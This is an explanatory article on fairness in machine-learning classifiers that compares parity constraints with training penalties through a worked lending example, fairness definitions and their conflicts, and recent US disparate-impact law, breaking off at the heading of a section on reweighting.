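# Parity constraints and classifier penalties in machine-learning fairness: definitions, trade-offs and experimental comparisons

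## The two approaches and an example

Fairness in machine learning is the study of how predictive models affect different groups of people, and of how to change a model when its effects differ too much between groups. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which assign each case to one of two classes, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan. A parity constraint requires that a stated rate, such as the share of applicants a bank approves, differ between groups by no more than a stated amount. A classifier-level penalty is a term added to the quantity that training minimises, and it grows as the classifier's output depends more on group membership.

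The constraint sets a target by specifying what must be equal, or nearly equal, while the penalty is a method of steering training. They are not strict alternatives, because a developer can use a penalty to pursue the same equality that a constraint would require. Whether the two produce the same classifier depends on how training works.

### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

In the lending example below, a classifier uses information such as an applicant's income and credit history to predict whether the applicant will repay. The true answer is the applicant's label. The positive label means "repays" and the positive decision means "approve". Many credit models predict default instead, which makes default the positive class and swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes this as a frequent source of confusion.

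Accuracy is the share of people for whom the guess matches the label. To make a classifier accurate, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a loss on past cases. The loss measures how bad a prediction is, given the truth. The simplest loss is 1 for every wrong guess and 0 for every right one, so its average is the error rate. In practice developers mostly train on a smoother function, because an error count changes only in jumps, and a gradient method can't use it to work out which way to adjust the numbers.

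Most classifiers first compute a score, in this case the estimated probability that the applicant will repay, and then compare it with a threshold. If wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting an applicant are equally bad, the best threshold is 1/2. For an applicant whose true probability of repaying is p, approval is a mistake with probability 1 − p and rejection is a mistake with probability p, so approval is less likely to be a mistake exactly when p exceeds 1/2. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the best threshold changes.

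The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as sex or race, that divides people into the groups being compared. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act keep attributes such as race and gender out of lending decisions (Franks and Miroshnikov, 2025, *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*). A model is group-blind if it does not use the protected attribute when it produces a decision, and group-aware if it does.

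A classifier trained without the sensitive attribute can still compute nearly the same function as one trained with it, because other features correlate with the attribute. Each correlation may be weak, but *Classification* shows that many such features together can predict group membership quite accurately. This is one reason to measure the decisions themselves for each group.

That comparison also depends on the base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive. In lending, this is the share who would repay.

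### The lending example

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 500 in group A and 500 in group B. Each applicant has one of four repayment scores. The scores are accurate probabilities within each group, so about 60 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.6 would repay in either group.

| Repayment score | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Would repay in A | Would repay in B | Decision at threshold 0.5 |
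|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 200 | 100 | 160 | 80 | Approve |
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | Approve |
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 | Reject |
| 0.2 | 100 | 200 | 20 | 40 | Reject |
| All | 500 | 500 | 280 | 220 | |

The base rates are 280/500 = 56% in group A and 220/500 = 44% in group B. With the threshold at 0.5, the bank approves 300 people (60%) in A and 200 (40%) in B. The demographic parity gap is the difference between these approval rates, 20 percentage points.

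The bank's decisions are correct 72% of the time in both groups. In group A, 220 approved applicants repay and 140 rejected applicants would have defaulted, so 360 of the 500 decisions are correct. In group B, the corresponding figures are 140 and 220, which also total 360. Group A has more loans that go bad (80, compared with 60 in group B) and fewer refusals of people who would have repaid (60, compared with 80). No rule that uses only these scores and group membership can be correct more than 72% of the time, so any such rule that narrows the gap can at best match the current accuracy.

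The assumption of accurate scores is fairly realistic for a well-trained model. *Classification* reports a test with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Without any fairness intervention, its predicted probabilities came close to the observed frequencies in each of the three largest racial groups and for both men and women. According to the chapter, this generally fails if the features give the model no way to detect group membership. Real credit data also roughly match the pattern in the table. In Federal Reserve statistics from 2003, covering 174,047 people, the distribution of credit scores differed strongly by race, but people with the same score had reasonably similar repayment records across groups.

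Treating both mistakes as equally costly is a bigger simplification. A bank loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one, and the chapter's credit analysis assumes a ratio of six to one. At that ratio, the break-even score is 6/7, about 0.86, and the bank in the table would lend to nobody. Counting both mistakes equally keeps the arithmetic simple and matches most experiments in the field, which measure accuracy.

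### A limit and a price

Suppose the bank limits the gap to 5 percentage points. With this limit as a parity constraint, the optimisation problem is to find the classifier with the lowest error among those whose gap is 0.05 or less. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) formulates demographic parity this way, minimising the error rate while keeping an unfairness measure at or below a chosen bound. The bound, here 0.05, is the slack. The threshold rule in the table has a gap of 0.20, so it is excluded however accurate it is. The bank can check the limit on the day it makes its decisions, years before it learns who repaid, because the check needs only the decisions and the group memberships.

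A penalty rules nothing out. It changes what each classifier costs:

training objective = error + λ × gap

The penalty weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against prediction error. At λ = 0, the penalty has no effect and training is ordinary. At λ = 0.5, the threshold rule has a total of 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.38, and any classifier with a lower total is preferred, whether the reduction comes from fewer errors or a smaller gap. Papers do not all scale the weight in the same way, so reported values of λ should be compared only after checking the scaling. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) multiplies the loss by 1 − λ and the gap by λ, so a weight of 0.5 in its formula corresponds to a weight of 1 in the sum above.

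Here the penalty is the demographic parity gap itself, so it serves a parity goal. *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization* (2023) describes fairness penalties in general as proxies for a constraint, either demographic parity or equalised odds (the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group). Some penalties are less directly tied to a particular rate. They can measure the correlation between scores and the protected attribute, or how well an adversary, a second classifier trained to guess the attribute, succeeds.

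The limit is arguably more transparent than the penalty. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the balance that a penalty strikes "opaque" and finds a constrained model easier to understand. The lending example supports this up to a point. A regulator or an applicant can understand a slack of 5 points, but nobody can tell from λ = 0.5 alone what gap the finished classifier will have.

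But the advantage depends on the limit applying to actual decisions. Hard constraints on a classifier often make the optimisation problem non-convex and poorly suited to gradient descent. In a non-convex problem, a search can settle on a solution that is only locally best. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) observes that researchers typically relax the constraints for this reason. A relaxed limit of 0.05 applies to a smoother substitute for the approval rates, so the bank must still measure the real gap afterwards, as it would with a penalty.

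### Where an intervention can act

The bank could intervene at three points: the data, the training or the decisions. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some past loans more weight. In-processing changes the training itself, and includes most penalties and constrained training. Post-processing changes decisions after training, usually with a separate threshold for each group. Of the 341 publications that Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected for *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, 123 work on the data, 212 on training and 56 on decisions, and 70 of them combine stages. Pre-processing and post-processing are practical because a developer can leave the learning software unchanged. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023) describes post-processing as scalable because engineers can attach it to a model, or remove it, with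 little or no retuning. In-processing methods need access to the objective, but as Caton and Haas (2020) point out in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, only they can optimise for fairness while the model is learning. Post-processing can also use penalties. Franks and Miroshnikov, for example, minimise a loss plus a weighted penalty over corrections to an already trained model.

### The history of the labels

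The terminology of fairness has long been inconsistent. Caton and Haas trace the subject back to research on educational tests and hiring in the 1960s and 1970s, particularly after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Researchers at that time already disagreed about how to define fairness and found that some definitions were incompatible, but they reached no consensus. When many machine-learning researchers took up the problem, from about 2016, they introduced still more terms. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) opened *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* by complaining of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation".

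Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) used "parity" broadly in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*. Parity in treatment means that the system does not use the protected attribute, and parity in impact means that groups receive beneficial decisions at equal rates, either among everyone or among people with the same true label. They contrasted parity with "preference-based" fairness, which borrows the idea of envy-freeness from economics. Decisions satisfy preferred treatment if no group would get more beneficial decisions by presenting itself as another group. Decisions satisfy preferred impact if every group gets at least as many beneficial decisions as it would under a classifier that satisfies parity in impact. Zafar and colleagues objected that parity can be too strict, lowering accuracy and sometimes taking benefits from one group without giving any to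 another.

In the lending example, the threshold rule has a demographic parity gap of 20 points but can still offer preferred impact. Compared with a parity rule that approves 40% of each group, it gives group B the same number of loans and group A more, so it offers preferred impact. It fails against a parity rule that approves 60% of each group, because its approval rate for group B is 20 points lower. The result therefore depends on which parity rule is chosen for comparison, whereas a plain limit on the gap requires no such choice. Parity and preference are different targets, but both can be imposed through constraints, and Zafar and colleagues train their preference-based classifiers this way.

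Other writers define "parity" differently. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies (2018) criticised "classification parity", the equality of common error measures across groups. Caton and Haas use "parity-based metrics" only for comparisons of positive-decision rates. They class equalised odds as a "confusion matrix-based" metric, named after the table of right and wrong predictions from which its rates are calculated. Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021) also use the narrow definition in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, while Franks and Miroshnikov use the broad one, which includes equalised odds.

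Papers also differ in how they name and group the methods. Hort and colleagues separate regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss, from constraints, which set limits on bias that training may not breach, and they put adversarial methods in a class of their own. Wan and colleagues group constraints and regularisers as "explicit" methods because both write a fairness measure into the objective. They call adversarial learning "implicit" because it works on the model's internal representation of the data. The benchmark *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) also uses three classes, but different ones: gap regularisation, independence constraints and adversarial learning.

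The Prejudice Remover, a method from 2012, adds a term to the loss that measures how much information predictions carry about the protected attribute. Hort and colleagues list it under regularisation, while Han and colleagues list it under independence constraints. A reader relying on these headings could therefore count the same method as evidence for penalties in one survey and for constraints in the other. It is safer to classify a method by its objective, treating it as a constraint if it sets a limit on a rate and as a penalty if it adds a weighted term to the loss. By that test, the "fairness constraints" of Franks and Miroshnikov are a penalty, since their method minimises the loss plus a weighted measure of bias.

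Their paper also calls the demographic parity gap at one threshold "classifier bias". In one version, "model bias" is the average of that gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For the bank's scores, classifier bias is 20 points at a threshold of 0.5, and model bias is 12 points. The average is lower because the two groups have identical approval rates at thresholds below 0.2 and above 0.8.

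## Parity constraints and the arguments for them

The 20-point demographic parity gap is calculated over all loan applicants. Other parity constraints apply only to part of each group, such as the people who would repay. The same decisions can satisfy one of these constraints while violating demographic parity.

### The main definitions

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the bank approves an applicant, and Y = 1 means the applicant would repay. P(D = 1 | A) is the probability that the bank approves someone from group A. Any other condition after the bar restricts the probability to applicants who also meet that condition.

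Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B)

Y does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference who would repay.

Conditional parity requires equal approval rates among people who share a characteristic L that the bank may legitimately consider, such as an income band:

P(D = 1 | L = l, A) = P(D = 1 | L = l, B) for every value l

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) call this conditional statistical parity in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*. Whether a decision rule satisfies it depends largely on the choice of L. If L is the repayment score, the bank already satisfies it, because in both groups it approves everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.8 and nobody else. The remaining dispute is whether the score is a legitimate basis for the decision.

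Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning equal approval rates among people who would repay:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

Equalised odds adds the same requirement for people who would default, whose approval rate is the false positive rate:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced both in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

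Predictive parity swaps the decision and the label. It requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, a rate known as precision:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B)

With its threshold at 0.5, the bank violates every one of these criteria except conditional parity on the score.

| Rate | Criterion | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
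| Approval rate | Demographic parity | 300 of 500 (60.0%) | 200 of 500 (40.0%) | 20.0 points | 0.67 |
| True positive rate | Equal opportunity, equalised odds | 220 of 280 (78.6%) | 140 of 220 (63.6%) | 14.9 points | 0.81 |
| False positive rate | Equalised odds | 80 of 220 (36.4%) | 60 of 280 (21.4%) | 14.9 points | 0.59 |
| Precision | Predictive parity | 220 of 300 (73.3%) | 140 of 200 (70.0%) | 3.3 points | 0.95 |

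A slack of 5 points would therefore allow these decisions under predictive parity and forbid them under the other three criteria in the table.

### Differences, ratios and whole distributions

Limiting the difference between two rates is not equivalent to limiting their ratio. A bank that approved 6% of one group and 1% of the other would satisfy a 5-point limit on the difference, even though the first group would be six times as likely to get a loan. The weakness of ratios is that they depend on which outcome one counts. Approval rates of 99% and 97% have a ratio of 0.98, while the corresponding rejection rates of 1% and 3% have a ratio of 0.33, although the difference is 2 points in both cases.

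Both kinds of limit normally apply to decisions at one threshold. Suppose the bank keeps its threshold for group B but approves only the people in group A who score 0.8. It now approves 40% of each group, so the demographic parity gap is zero. The scores still average 0.56 in group A and 0.44 in group B. If the bank then set interest rates by score, the difference between the groups would return.

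A stricter version of demographic parity requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in both groups, which makes approval rates equal at every threshold. Equal average scores do not guarantee this. If everyone in one group scores 0.45 and the other group is split evenly between 0.1 and 0.8, both groups average 0.45, but a threshold of 0.5 would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second. The stricter version makes sense for a score that several departments will use in different ways, but it restricts the model more than necessary for a single yes-or-no decision.

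### Why the criteria conflict

Approving 40% of each group equalizes approval rates but changes the gaps in the other criteria. Precision rises to 80% in group A and stays at 70% in group B, so the precision gap triples. The true positive rate in group A, previously the higher of the two, falls to 57.1%, below group B's 63.6%.

A better rule could not avoid this entirely. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalised odds, with a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f in both groups. In a group with base rate p, it approves a share p × t + (1 − p) × f of applicants. The base rates in the example are 12 points apart, so the demographic parity gap is 0.12 × (t − f). The gap is zero only when t equals f, which means the classifier approves future defaulters at the same rate as people who would repay.

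Predictive parity and equalised odds also conflict, as Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. Among all members of a group, the share who are approved and repay is p × TPR, and the share who are approved and default is (1 − p) × FPR. Precision fixes the ratio between these two shares. Rearranging gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates are proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is each group's base rate. With base rates of 56% in group A and 44% in group B, the false positive rate in group A would have to be 1.62 times the rate in group B. The two rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the classifier approves no defaulters.

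Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Calibration within groups means that a score of 0.6 corresponds to a 60% chance of a positive label in each group. Balance means that people with the same true label have the same average score in each group. Scores can meet both conditions only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The bank's scores are calibrated, so they can't be balanced. People who would repay have an average score of 0.66 in group A and 0.56 in group B, while people who would default average 0.44 and 0.34.

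These theorems concern exact equality, whereas a parity constraint usually allows some slack. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how large the violations must be. For a classifier, their equation has this form:

error × difference in group mix = gaps among people with the same decision + gaps among people with the same label

The error is the mean squared difference between each person's outcome (1 for repaying, 0 for defaulting) and the overall repayment rate of the people who received the same decision. In the example, that rate is 0.72 for approved applicants and 0.28 for rejected ones, so the error is 0.2016. Group A makes up 56% of the people who would repay and 44% of those who would default, a difference of 0.12. Multiplying the error by this difference gives 0.0242, which Elzayn and Goldin call the total unfairness budget.

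On the other side of the equation, the gaps in repayment rates among approved and among rejected applicants contribute 0.0080, and the gaps in true and false positive rates contribute 0.0162. A gap contributes more if the decision or label is common and both groups are well represented in it. The formula also multiplies the gaps in true and false positive rates by 0.44, the difference between 0.72 and 0.28.

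Under the rule that approves 40% of each group, the total grows slightly to 0.0250, because the decisions are now less informative about repayment. The same-decision gaps rise to 0.0300, and the same-label gaps become −0.0050, which is negative because they now favour group B. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small. Elzayn and Goldin say they don't mean that such offsets are ethically acceptable.

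They tested the equation on several datasets, including COMPAS, which covers defendants scored by a tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. They trained four types of model without the protected attribute, varied the number of features and recalibrated the scores. The measured total closely followed the predicted line and fell as extra features improved accuracy, although the share of each kind of gap changed. They then applied fairness methods from two standard software libraries and a logistic regression that penalised imbalance. Methods that reduced one gap tended to increase another and raise the total. Increasing the penalty weight reduced imbalance but increased miscalibration and lowered accuracy.

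The close fit is expected because the equation follows from algebra. The finding that existing fairness methods reduced accuracy, and so increased the total, is more informative. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements in binary prediction, but this holds only for the gaps in their equation, which do not include demographic parity. A perfect predictor would reduce their total to zero and still approve 56% of group A and 44% of group B.

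In practice, the conflict may be milder than the theorems suggest. Bell and colleagues (2023), cited by Elzayn and Goldin, found that allowing small violations can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria approximately, especially with a better model. The conflict also need not arise when the outcome is a quantity, such as the share of a loan that a borrower repays. In one constructed case, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's only input is whether a person's outcome is above or below one half. It predicts 0.75 for people above and 0.25 for people below. If group membership depends only on which half the outcome is in, the predictions are calibrated and balanced in both groups, even though average outcomes differ between the groups and the predictions are imperfect.

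### The case for equal approval rates

Since the criteria conflict, someone has to choose between them, and arithmetic alone can't determine that choice. The argument for demographic parity usually starts from the causes of the difference in base rates. Suppose group B repays less often because employers have long paid its members less, leaving them with smaller savings. Even if the bank's predictions are perfectly accurate, by acting on them it gives fewer loans to people who are already worse off because of an injustice, and may make it harder for them to catch up. Equal opportunity does little to prevent this, because it takes the existing difference in who would repay as given.

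A separate argument for demographic parity is that the recorded labels may be wrong. Suppose faulty records list 60 members of group B as defaulters when they repaid. The true base rate is then 56% in both groups, and the apparent difference is a measurement error. Equal opportunity, equalised odds and predictive parity would inherit this error because they use the recorded labels, but demographic parity would not. In lending, the bank also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. If it has rejected most of group B in the past, it has little evidence that could show it was wrong.

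Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) made the underlying assumptions explicit in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguished the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as reliability, from the features it can observe, such as a credit history. The view they called "what you see is what you get" holds that the features reflect the qualities reasonably well. The view they called "we're all equal" holds that groups do not differ in the qualities, so any observed difference comes from distorted measurement. Demographic parity follows naturally from the second view but looks arbitrary under the first. The bank can't tell from its data which view is right, because the data don't include the qualities themselves.

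The argument from distorted measurement supports exactly equal rates only if the distortion explains the whole difference between the groups. If the records misclassify 20 members of group B instead of 60, the true base rate is 48%, and equal approval rates overcorrect. Corbett-Davies treats biased labels as a serious problem but favours improving the measurement. That is better when possible, but a bank that must decide this month may have no better records.

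The argument from unjust causes does not depend on measurement error. Its weak point is the step from "this difference is unjust" to "the bank should correct it". A critic can accept the injustice and still think that wages, schooling or public subsidies are the right place for a remedy, particularly if loans that borrowers can't repay leave them worse off. Defenders of parity can answer that other remedies may never come, and that a bank that waits for them helps keep the difference in place.

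### Objections to demographic parity

The main objection to demographic parity is that it ignores qualification. Hardt, Price and Srebro pointed out that it can rule out a perfect predictor. In the lending example, approving exactly the people who would repay produces a 12-point gap in approval rates, so a parity constraint with a slack of 5 points would forbid it. Equal opportunity and equalised odds would both allow it.

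Demographic parity also permits careless selection. Suppose the bank approves the 200 people in group A who score 0.8 and chooses 200 people in group B by lottery. Both approval rates are 40%, but about 20% of the approved borrowers in group A would default, compared with 56% in group B. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) warned in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a decision-maker could deliberately choose weak candidates from a group so that their poor results appear to justify later discrimination. They also described how an advertiser could reach equal shares of two groups while selecting the members of one group least likely to be interested.

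Their alternative, individual fairness, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. This would forbid the lottery, which gives an applicant from group B with a score of 0.8 a different chance from an applicant from group A with the same score. But someone has to supply a measure of how similar two applicants are for the purpose of a loan. If that measure relies on distorted credit histories, the same dispute about measurement arises.

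A defender of demographic parity can reply that a model can be trained to minimise error while satisfying the constraint. Such a model will choose the applicants with the highest scores in each group instead of choosing at random. This answers the worry about deliberate abuse. It is less convincing when the bank knows less about one group, because that group's scores will then cluster around its average, and choosing the highest will be close to choosing at random.

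Equalised odds deals with this better. If the bank can't identify good borrowers in group B, it has to perform equally badly in group A, which gives it a financial reason to collect better data. Equal opportunity alone doesn't give it that reason. If the bank approves a random 57% of group B, its true positive rate there is 57%, the same as it gets by approving only the top scorers in group A. Only the false positive rates differ, at 57% in group B and 18% in group A.

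Corbett-Davies also objected to error-rate criteria. Error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on how the decision-maker treats people. The bank applies one threshold to equally accurate scores, but the true positive rates differ by 15 points because a larger share of the good borrowers in group B score below the threshold. To remove that gap, the bank would have to treat people differently even when they are equally likely to repay. Corbett-Davies would generally apply one threshold to the best available risk estimates. Calibration is not a sufficient safeguard either, because a lender could ignore income and savings, score everyone by neighbourhood, and still produce calibrated scores while shutting out creditworthy people in poor areas.

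The argument for a single threshold is persuasive where the labels are trustworthy and the decision-maker has used the relevant information, but it does not address objections to the causes of the risk.

### Preferences instead of parity

The preference-based criteria of Zafar and colleagues avoid some of these objections, because no group has to lose positive decisions just to match another. In their main example, one of two features predicts the label well for women and the other predicts it well for men. The most accurate single classifier rejects every man. A single classifier constrained to satisfy parity rejects women who belong in the positive class. Separate classifiers for men and women give both groups more positive decisions than the parity rule does, and are more accurate than either single classifier.

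Preferred impact comes from bargaining theory, in which two parties negotiate over a surplus and each receives a fallback if they fail to agree. Here the parity rule is the fallback. Any classifier that satisfies parity also satisfies preferred impact, so the best classifier under preferred impact is at least as accurate as the best one under parity.

Preferred treatment, the requirement that no group would do better under another group's rule, can contradict demographic parity. When the bank approves 40% of each group using separate thresholds, group A would prefer group B's threshold, which would approve 60% of group A. The original threshold of 0.5 satisfies preferred treatment despite the 20-point gap in approval rates, because everyone faces the same rule. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks injustice caused group B's lower scores.

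Zafar and colleagues accept that parity is sometimes the right goal. They also define preferences at the group level, so a rule that a group prefers can still leave some of its members worse off.

### The four-fifths rule and disparate-impact law

The best-known legal measure of unequal selection is the four-fifths rule, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest rate among the groups. If the bank's table described job applicants, the ratio of 0.67 would be below that threshold. With group A at 60%, group B would need a rate of at least 48%.

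The rule is not a strict parity constraint. Smaller differences can count if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if the numbers are too small to be reliable. A low ratio is evidence for the first step of a disparate-impact claim, which challenges a neutral practice because of its unequal effects, but it does not establish that an employer broke the law.

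The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote them into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The complaining party must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A parity constraint has no equivalent of the business-necessity defence, since it excludes any classifier that violates it, however useful.

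The federal government has been withdrawing from this area of law since 2025. According to the Justice Department's summary, Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 rejected disparate-impact liability where differences in outcomes create a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination. In December 2025 the department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional.

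The Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race. The main example in its opinion is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the New Haven, Connecticut, fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The complaining party would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and identify an alternative that works just as well, taking cost into account.

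That last requirement would be hard to meet in the example. No applicant has a score of exactly 0.5, so changing any decision to narrow the gap lowers expected accuracy. Someone challenging the employer would need to find a better test.

The opinion also has implications for parity constraints, although it does not discuss how to train a model. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that reasoning, training a model under a racial parity constraint would be intentional discrimination even if the model were group-blind, because the employer would have chosen the constraint to change the balance.

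In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from 2021 to 2025, argues that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects every group equally, so an employer can comply by using requirements that measure the ability to do the job. In 2021 the EEOC obtained relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test that it could not show was related to driving. Some of the women had already done the work successfully. Burrows argues that the same question, whether a requirement is related to the job, applies to automated hiring tools, which can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain.

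This is a good answer when a test measures the wrong thing. It is less complete when a valid test produces a large disparity, because the employer must then predict whether a court will accept its justification, and adjusting the results may seem safer. The legal opinion relies on court cases and incentives, and does not measure how often employers adjust results for this reason.

The opinion did not change the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling. The law firm Ogletree Deakins makes the same point about the EEOC's regulatory plans, since private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027. By October it had sent the rescission to the White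 House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. Employers would lose an accepted method of proving that a test is valid but could still face the same claims.

The data needed to detect disparities may also become scarcer. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending its annual reports of larger employers' workers by race and sex, calling them unnecessary for enforcement and potentially unconstitutional. The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact standard the same month (ABC News, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*). In August the Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate-impact cases as well (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

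Some states are moving the other way. Ogletree Deakins reports that a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools or enforce their own disparate-impact standards, so a national employer may have to follow the strictest of these rules.

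## Training a model to meet a stated limit

Once the bank has chosen a parity constraint, it still has to find an accurate classifier that satisfies it. For demographic parity, the problem is:

minimise P(D ≠ Y) subject to |P(D = 1 | A) − P(D = 1 | B)| ≤ ε

P(D ≠ Y) is the error rate, and ε is the slack.

Gradient training can't work on this problem directly, because approval rates, like error counts, change only in jumps. In the lending example, nobody scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so raising group A's threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 leaves the gap at 20 points. Once the threshold passes 0.6, the bank rejects another 100 people, and group A's approval rate drops from 60% to 40%. The gradient of the gap is zero between such jumps and undefined at them, so it gives no direction for improvement.

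Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, point to two further obstacles. With a neural network, both the loss and the limit are non-convex. The rates also depend on every parameter of the model and on the whole dataset, so calculating them takes a lot of computation.

### Group thresholds

To meet the limit without gradients, the bank can train a model as usual and then choose a threshold for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this form of post-processing in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

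Changing the least certain decisions narrows the gap with the smallest loss of accuracy. Rejecting an applicant with a score of 0.6 instead of approving them lowers the chance of a correct decision from 0.6 to 0.4, an average loss of 0.2 correct decisions. Approving a previously rejected applicant with a score of 0.4 causes the same loss. Narrowing the gap by one point takes five switches, so it results in one fewer correct decision per 1,000.

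| Limit on the gap | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 72% |
| 10 points | 55% | 45% | 71% |
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | 70% |

For exact parity, the bank approves 250 people in each group. In group A, it approves everyone who scores 0.8 and half of those who score 0.6. In group B, it approves everyone who scores 0.6 or more and half of those who score 0.4. No threshold can separate people with the same score, so the bank needs a lottery. For example, it could choose each group A applicant's threshold at random from 0.5 and 0.7. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) define such mixtures of thresholds formally in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*.

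The limit does not settle how many loans the bank makes. Any common approval rate between 40% and 60% gives the same 70% accuracy.

Exact parity also changes the true positive rates to 67.9% in group A and 72.7% in group B, turning the original 15-point difference in favour of A into a 5-point difference in favour of B. If the bank wanted equalised odds instead, it could approve about 52.5% of A and 47.5% of B. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of 70.5% and a false positive rate of 29.5%, and accuracy would be 70.5%. The demographic parity gap would be 4.9 points, so the bank could satisfy equalised odds exactly and demographic parity with a slack of 5 points.

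When the scores are true probabilities, setting a suitable threshold for each group is optimal for a broad family of parity constraints, a result that Jiang and Dobriban credit to Celis and colleagues (2019). Real scores are estimates, so a mediocre model with the best thresholds may perform worse than a model trained to meet the limit. For a US lender, the larger obstacle is legal, because group thresholds use the protected attribute in the decision itself. Most of the methods below use it only during training.

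### The covariance proxy

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, replaced the approval rates with an average that a gradient can follow. Their method suits classifiers that draw a boundary between approvals and rejections, such as logistic regression. Each applicant i has a signed distance dᵢ from that boundary, positive on the approval side and negative on the other. Let zᵢ be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and let z̄ be its average. The proxy is the covariance between group and distance:

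(1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄) × dᵢ

As a simple example, if the distance is the score minus 0.5, its average is 0.06 in group A and −0.06 in group B. The covariance is the difference between these averages multiplied by both groups' shares of the applicants, or 0.12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03.

Training minimises the usual loss while keeping the covariance between group membership and the model's score between −c and c, where c is the chosen limit. In a linear model, this covariance is proportional to the weights, so the problem stays convex and a standard solver can find the best solution. The trained classifier does not use group membership to make predictions.

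Zafar and colleagues also reversed the problem, with the business-necessity defence in mind. In this version, the bank makes the covariance as small as possible while keeping the loss no more than a chosen percentage above the unconstrained minimum. A stricter variant limits the extra loss for each person, which can ensure that selected applicants' estimated chances do not fall.

In the journal version, *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to differences in error rates. They call the covariance a tractable proxy. Because c limits the covariance and not the gap itself, the bank can't set c to 5 percentage points. It has to try values of c and measure the gap each one produces.

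### Reweighting and retraining

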